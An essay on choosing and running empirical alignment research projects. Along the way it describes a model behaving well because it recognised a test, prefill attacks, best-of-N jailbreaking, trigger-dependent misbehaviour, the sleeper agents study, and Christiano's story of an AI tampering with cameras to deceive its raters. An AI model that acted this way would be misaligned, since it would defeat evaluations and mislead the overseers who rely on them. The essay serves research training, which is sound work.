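More data solves these problems only if the test resembles real use. The $3/n$ limit assumes that the replies come from the same mix of situations as the conversations she cares about. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done, breaks this assumption. Another 10,000 of Anthropic's invented scenarios would probably have produced another zero and a misleadingly narrow interval. Other tests may have the same weakness, since Google DeepMind calls today's alignment tests highly contrived and confounded in many ways.

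Quick experiments are more useful for looking for failures than for estimating how often they happen. Under Nanda's exception for existence claims, one convincing example is enough to show that a model can do something, however the researcher found it. So she can choose the situations most likely to bring out the failure instead of typical ones. One quick technique is the *prefill attack*, in which she writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Google DeepMind found that this worked better than any other method for getting models to reveal secret knowledge. Those opening words may lead the model to invent the rest, so she needs to confirm it another way.

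A researcher can sometimes estimate how likely a rare failure is from a small number of attempts. Perez gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps sending variations of a forbidden request until the model complies. He and his colleagues plotted the negative logarithm of the attack's success rate against the computing power used for the attempts, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the points followed a straight line. With such a trend, a researcher can measure success over the first few hundred attempts and estimate it for many thousands. The estimate covers only the kind of attack she tried. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, or only when its context suggests nobody is watching, she has no trend to extend until she has found that condition at least once.

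## Choosing the project

The methods so far are for a researcher who already has a question. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* doesn't explain how to find one, because Perez considers project selection "important but orthogonal" to the rest of his advice.

A researcher who prefers quick experiments will also tend to prefer questions that quick experiments can answer. Perez makes speed one of his criteria in *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview. He treats it as a red flag if a round of experiments takes more than a day, let alone a week, or if the first experiment needs a month of preparation. In such cases he looks for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal. He allows exceptions for very good ideas, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been one, since it probably took OpenAI many months of skilled work to set up.

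Suppose the newcomer can study either whether a cluttered inbox makes a model more likely to lie, which she can test once each working day, or whether reinforcement learning causes evaluation awareness, which takes a week of training per test. She has ten weeks, and every attempt at either question has an independent 5% chance of giving a clear answer. Fifty attempts at the quick question give her a 92% chance of success, while ten attempts at the slow one give her 40%. She should choose the slow question only if its answer is worth at least 2.3 times as much. Speed matters a lot here, but she also needs some estimate of what each answer is worth before she can choose.

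Steinhardt's ordering rule has the same gap. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* he admits that researchers often ask how interesting a problem they can feasibly solve in some area, rather than whether one fixed problem is possible, so they work out what to aim for as they learn what is feasible. He doesn't think this changes his principles much, but he warns against trying only low-variance ideas.

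### Trying an idea before justifying it

Perez chooses some projects *top-down*, starting with a problem and looking for an approach. He chooses others *bottom-up*, pursuing an interesting result from something he tried on a model while working out which problem it might help with. Many of his projects mix the two. For example, his team chose adversarial robustness (making models resist attempts to break their safeguards) because it mattered, then used early results to decide whether to retrain the model, monitor its output or use its internals.

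Perez tries ideas early because he finds them hard to judge in the abstract. One of his examples is testing whether models know that they are in training or being tested. Whether such a project is worthwhile depends on its details, so he asked some models a question that had occurred to him and got interesting answers, which gave him something specific to discuss. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends the document to people whose judgement he trusts, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. The most useful criticism at this stage is often one that a prototype can't provide, that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

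A prototype also helped Perez drop a weaker project. He was paying a company to write questions that test whether models say they want power, and each round took about a week. One weekend he tried having a language model write them and soon had hundreds. He had been giving this work about 20% of his time, but the results were so much better than those of his main project that he switched. Perez thinks researchers often get trapped in projects that make some progress, but not enough, because continuing looks useful unless they compare it with other options.

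Perez still advises junior researchers against running two projects at once. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, because meetings, papers and learning the code take up the time. At 30 hours, she contributes about ten useful hours. A 40-hour week would yield 20 useful hours on one project, but almost none if she split it equally between two. He suggests that she instead talk to people about alternatives, write a two-page proposal for the best one, and perhaps pause her main project for a week to test it.

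One commenter under the interview thought this was a poor way to choose projects. He summarised it as doing whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about, and expected it to produce "very mediocre projects" that somebody else would have done anyway. The newcomer's two questions show how much duplication could matter. If there is a 60% chance that another researcher would soon answer the quick question, her work on it is worth 60% less. If that is so and nobody else would attempt the slow question, the slow question is a slightly better choice even when the two answers are equally valuable.

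Perez replied that the approach suits people who think some existing research agendas are promising and have too few people working on them. A fast researcher can then double the amount of good work on an agenda. He said that anyone who thinks the current agendas are poor or overcrowded should choose differently, and that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He suspects the real disagreement is over whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. Coding agents have since made experiments easier to run, which probably strengthens the commenter's case for any question an agent can handle.

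### Goals and comparative advantage

Schulman divides research into idea-driven and goal-driven work. An idea-driven researcher follows the literature until she sees how to improve on a paper. A goal-driven researcher picks something nobody has achieved and solves the problems that stand in the way. He recommends goal-driven work to most people, partly because researchers who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. Perez worries much less about competition. He tells newcomers that others have almost never done exactly their project, because so few people work on the same alignment problems, and that a rival's paper gives them results to compare with and build on.

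Schulman gives the example of trying to make a simulated humanoid learn to run. Meanwhile, DeepMind published a method that learned to play Atari games, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already tried that family of methods and found it unsuitable for running, so he kept working on another family. This led to PPO, now among his best-known work. Earlier, he had tried to make a robot tie knots, and the most influential result was his solution to a subproblem. In both cases the lasting result was a general method he had needed for the project, which fits his advice to avoid solutions that work only for the goal at hand.

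He also tells researchers to ask whether success would bring a 10% improvement or a tenfold one. Small improvements are worthwhile if they add up to something larger or are very simple. For example, he suggests that a method with a 10% gain should take only two lines of code.

Schulman had kept to that family of methods partly because it suited his strength in optimisation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes a rule of this, looking for important problems where its skills give it an edge. It lists skills such as working with a model's internals, investigating one behaviour in great depth, testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer, and finding things nobody thought to look for. The team thinks interpretability researchers were the right people to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the main result was a working intervention rather than an explanation. It reviews its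 strategy every so often, picks a few areas, and looks for projects within them instead of reasoning out every project from first principles.

The team leaves readers to judge their own situation. A newcomer may have none of these skills yet, but she might have an advantage from outside the field. If she has a law degree, for example, she can tell when a model gives in to a user's mistaken legal claim, which most machine-learning researchers can't.

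### Learning taste from a mentor

Nanda thinks beginners shouldn't expect to choose projects well. In *My Research Process*, he defines *research taste* as the intuitions and judgement that guide decisions with no obvious answer, such as which problem to work on, which anomaly to follow up, and which experiment will convince people. He compares acquiring taste to training a neural network on very little data, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a project was a good idea.

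A researcher whose projects take four months gets about three lessons a year in choosing projects, but if she designs an experiment every working day, she gets about 250 a year in experimental design. A mentor can narrow the gap. If she brings three decisions to each weekly meeting and writes down beforehand what she expects her mentor to recommend and why, she gets about 150 more lessons a year. When the mentor's answer surprises her, Nanda advises her to find out what the mentor saw that she missed, then repeat the reasoning in her own words and ask what she left out.

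This teaches her to predict her mentor, so she will learn the mentor's mistakes too. She still needs to review her finished projects and compare the results with her predictions. Nanda warns that most people feel confident in their judgement long before it is any good, and that watching an exciting idea fail is a useful corrective. Perez also recommends spending time with people who hold strong, controversial views, because newcomers can learn how they think and then disagree.

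Nanda suggests that beginners favour projects with quick feedback, because they learn faster from these than from a bold project that takes a year. Since beginners choose a project partly for practice, this is a reason to pick a quick question even if a slower one matters more. The reason becomes weaker as they gain experience.

### Testing a method by imagining its failure

Perez says that his style works less well for conceptual research, such as building a *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Researchers can't learn from experiments which fault would be worth demonstrating. Evan Hubinger, who worked with Perez on such a project, spent a week thinking about that question, and this partly led to their study of "sleeper agents". In that study, standard safety training failed in some cases to remove hidden behaviour from a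 model.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in 2021 how he evaluates proposed methods for training AI mainly by thinking them through. He looks for any plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. If he finds one, he rejects or revises the method.

Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each plan it could follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI follows the plan with the best-rated video. In Christiano's story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that tampers with the cameras in ways the raters can't detect, so the footage looks wonderful whatever happens. He doesn't know whether or when this would occur, but he can't rule it out, so he looks for a better method.

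He also tests the stories by adding detail until he finds them consistent or contradictory. To attack a later proposal, he imagined an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. This was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then gave the AI a coarser model that people still couldn't understand, and the difficulty remained.

This approach can find failures that would occur only in an AI more capable than any built so far. If the newcomer tried the camera method on a current model, the model probably couldn't deceive the raters in this way, so she would record a success. Christiano also expects to make faster progress with this approach, since it is often easier to think of one failure than to measure how a method behaves.

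But a story doesn't show him how likely the failure is, so he may reject a method that would work well in practice. If he finds no story, he may have lacked imagination. He also can't get quantities from stories. A safe system might cost 1.01 or 101 times as much as an ordinary one, and he says researchers will have to measure that. He expects experiments to reveal problems that nobody imagined, and he put the chance that theory would yield no big insights at about 50%. For these reasons he wants theoretical and experimental work to go on in parallel.

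The sleeper agents study started from a story about future AI in which a hidden goal survives safety training. The researchers trained a present-day model to act out the story so that they could measure how well safety training worked on it. Because they had planted the hidden behaviour themselves, the study couldn't show how likely a model is to develop such behaviour on its own.

### How much to read

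Perez used to spend a month reading before he chose a project. He stopped because much of what he read had little to do with alignment, and he now thinks the right amount of reading depends on the topic. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* generally prioritizes running experiments over reading, but makes an exception for areas with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as adversarial robustness. For most papers, Perez reads the title, abstract and first figure, and stops once he has the main idea. He reads all of a paper when it is directly about his project.

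In the interview, he recommends looking around a new area briefly. For example, if a day's search found nothing relevant, he would go back to experiments. Before a ten-week project, a day's search saves time on average if there is more than a 2% chance of discovering that somebody has already answered the question.

Nanda gives literature a larger role and counts awareness of it among the slower skills that beginners should build, but he advises them to skim most papers and study only a few in depth. He also warns that newcomers who catch up by reading may follow a trend that experienced researchers have already dropped, such as studying tiny networks trained on simple algorithms. Published papers are a biased sample, since failures rarely appear in print. Nanda suggests that readers guess a paper's method and results, then read on to check.

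Schulman recommends the most reading. He tells early-career researchers to split their reading about evenly between textbooks and papers, and to add doctoral theses, whose introductions and conclusions often give a good overview of a field. Perez focuses on what will help this month's project, whereas Schulman wants researchers to set aside time for general knowledge so that they keep learning after they know enough for their daily work.

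### What the advice assumes and what supports it

Perez is the most open about when his advice applies. He says that bottom-up work will probably go worse for junior researchers without a mentor to suggest a direction or check theirs. His working routine, which includes weekly meetings, is for junior collaborators whose direction he often sets, and he invites people with two or more first-author papers to work more independently. He also says that constant experimenting is most useful when experiments are quick and informative, as when a researcher samples from a language model over the internet.

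He doesn't discuss who pays for the models. Nanda does, telling beginners to buy a subscription at about $20 a month if they can and naming a free alternative. Schulman thinks researchers do better among colleagues who know their subject, and tells those without such colleagues to work harder and specialise. Google DeepMind's team says that its main aim is for advanced AI to go well and that it wants results within about ten years. Some critics reject that time limit, and the team accepts that people who expect AI to develop slowly won't share all of its urgency.

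All this advice rests mostly on its authors' own experience. Steinhardt makes the most specific claim in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, where he expects his ideas to at least double the productivity of readers who don't already work this way. He himself went from a nearly fruitless year to finishing a project every four months. Luck is unlikely to explain the change, because someone who averages three projects a year would have only about a 5% chance of finishing none in a given year. But he had made other changes too, and researchers improve with practice, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the method.

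Nanda reports that his own hunches about projects have a "decent hit rate" but gives no figures. Perez calls his tips a reasonable default and says that researchers can succeed in different ways. None of these authors compares newcomers who followed the advice with newcomers who didn't. Schulman does say that bursts of important work tend to come from a few groups. He attributes this to members' shared expertise and denies that they are dramatically smarter than everyone else. But the same pattern would appear if those groups hired the people who were already best at choosing problems.
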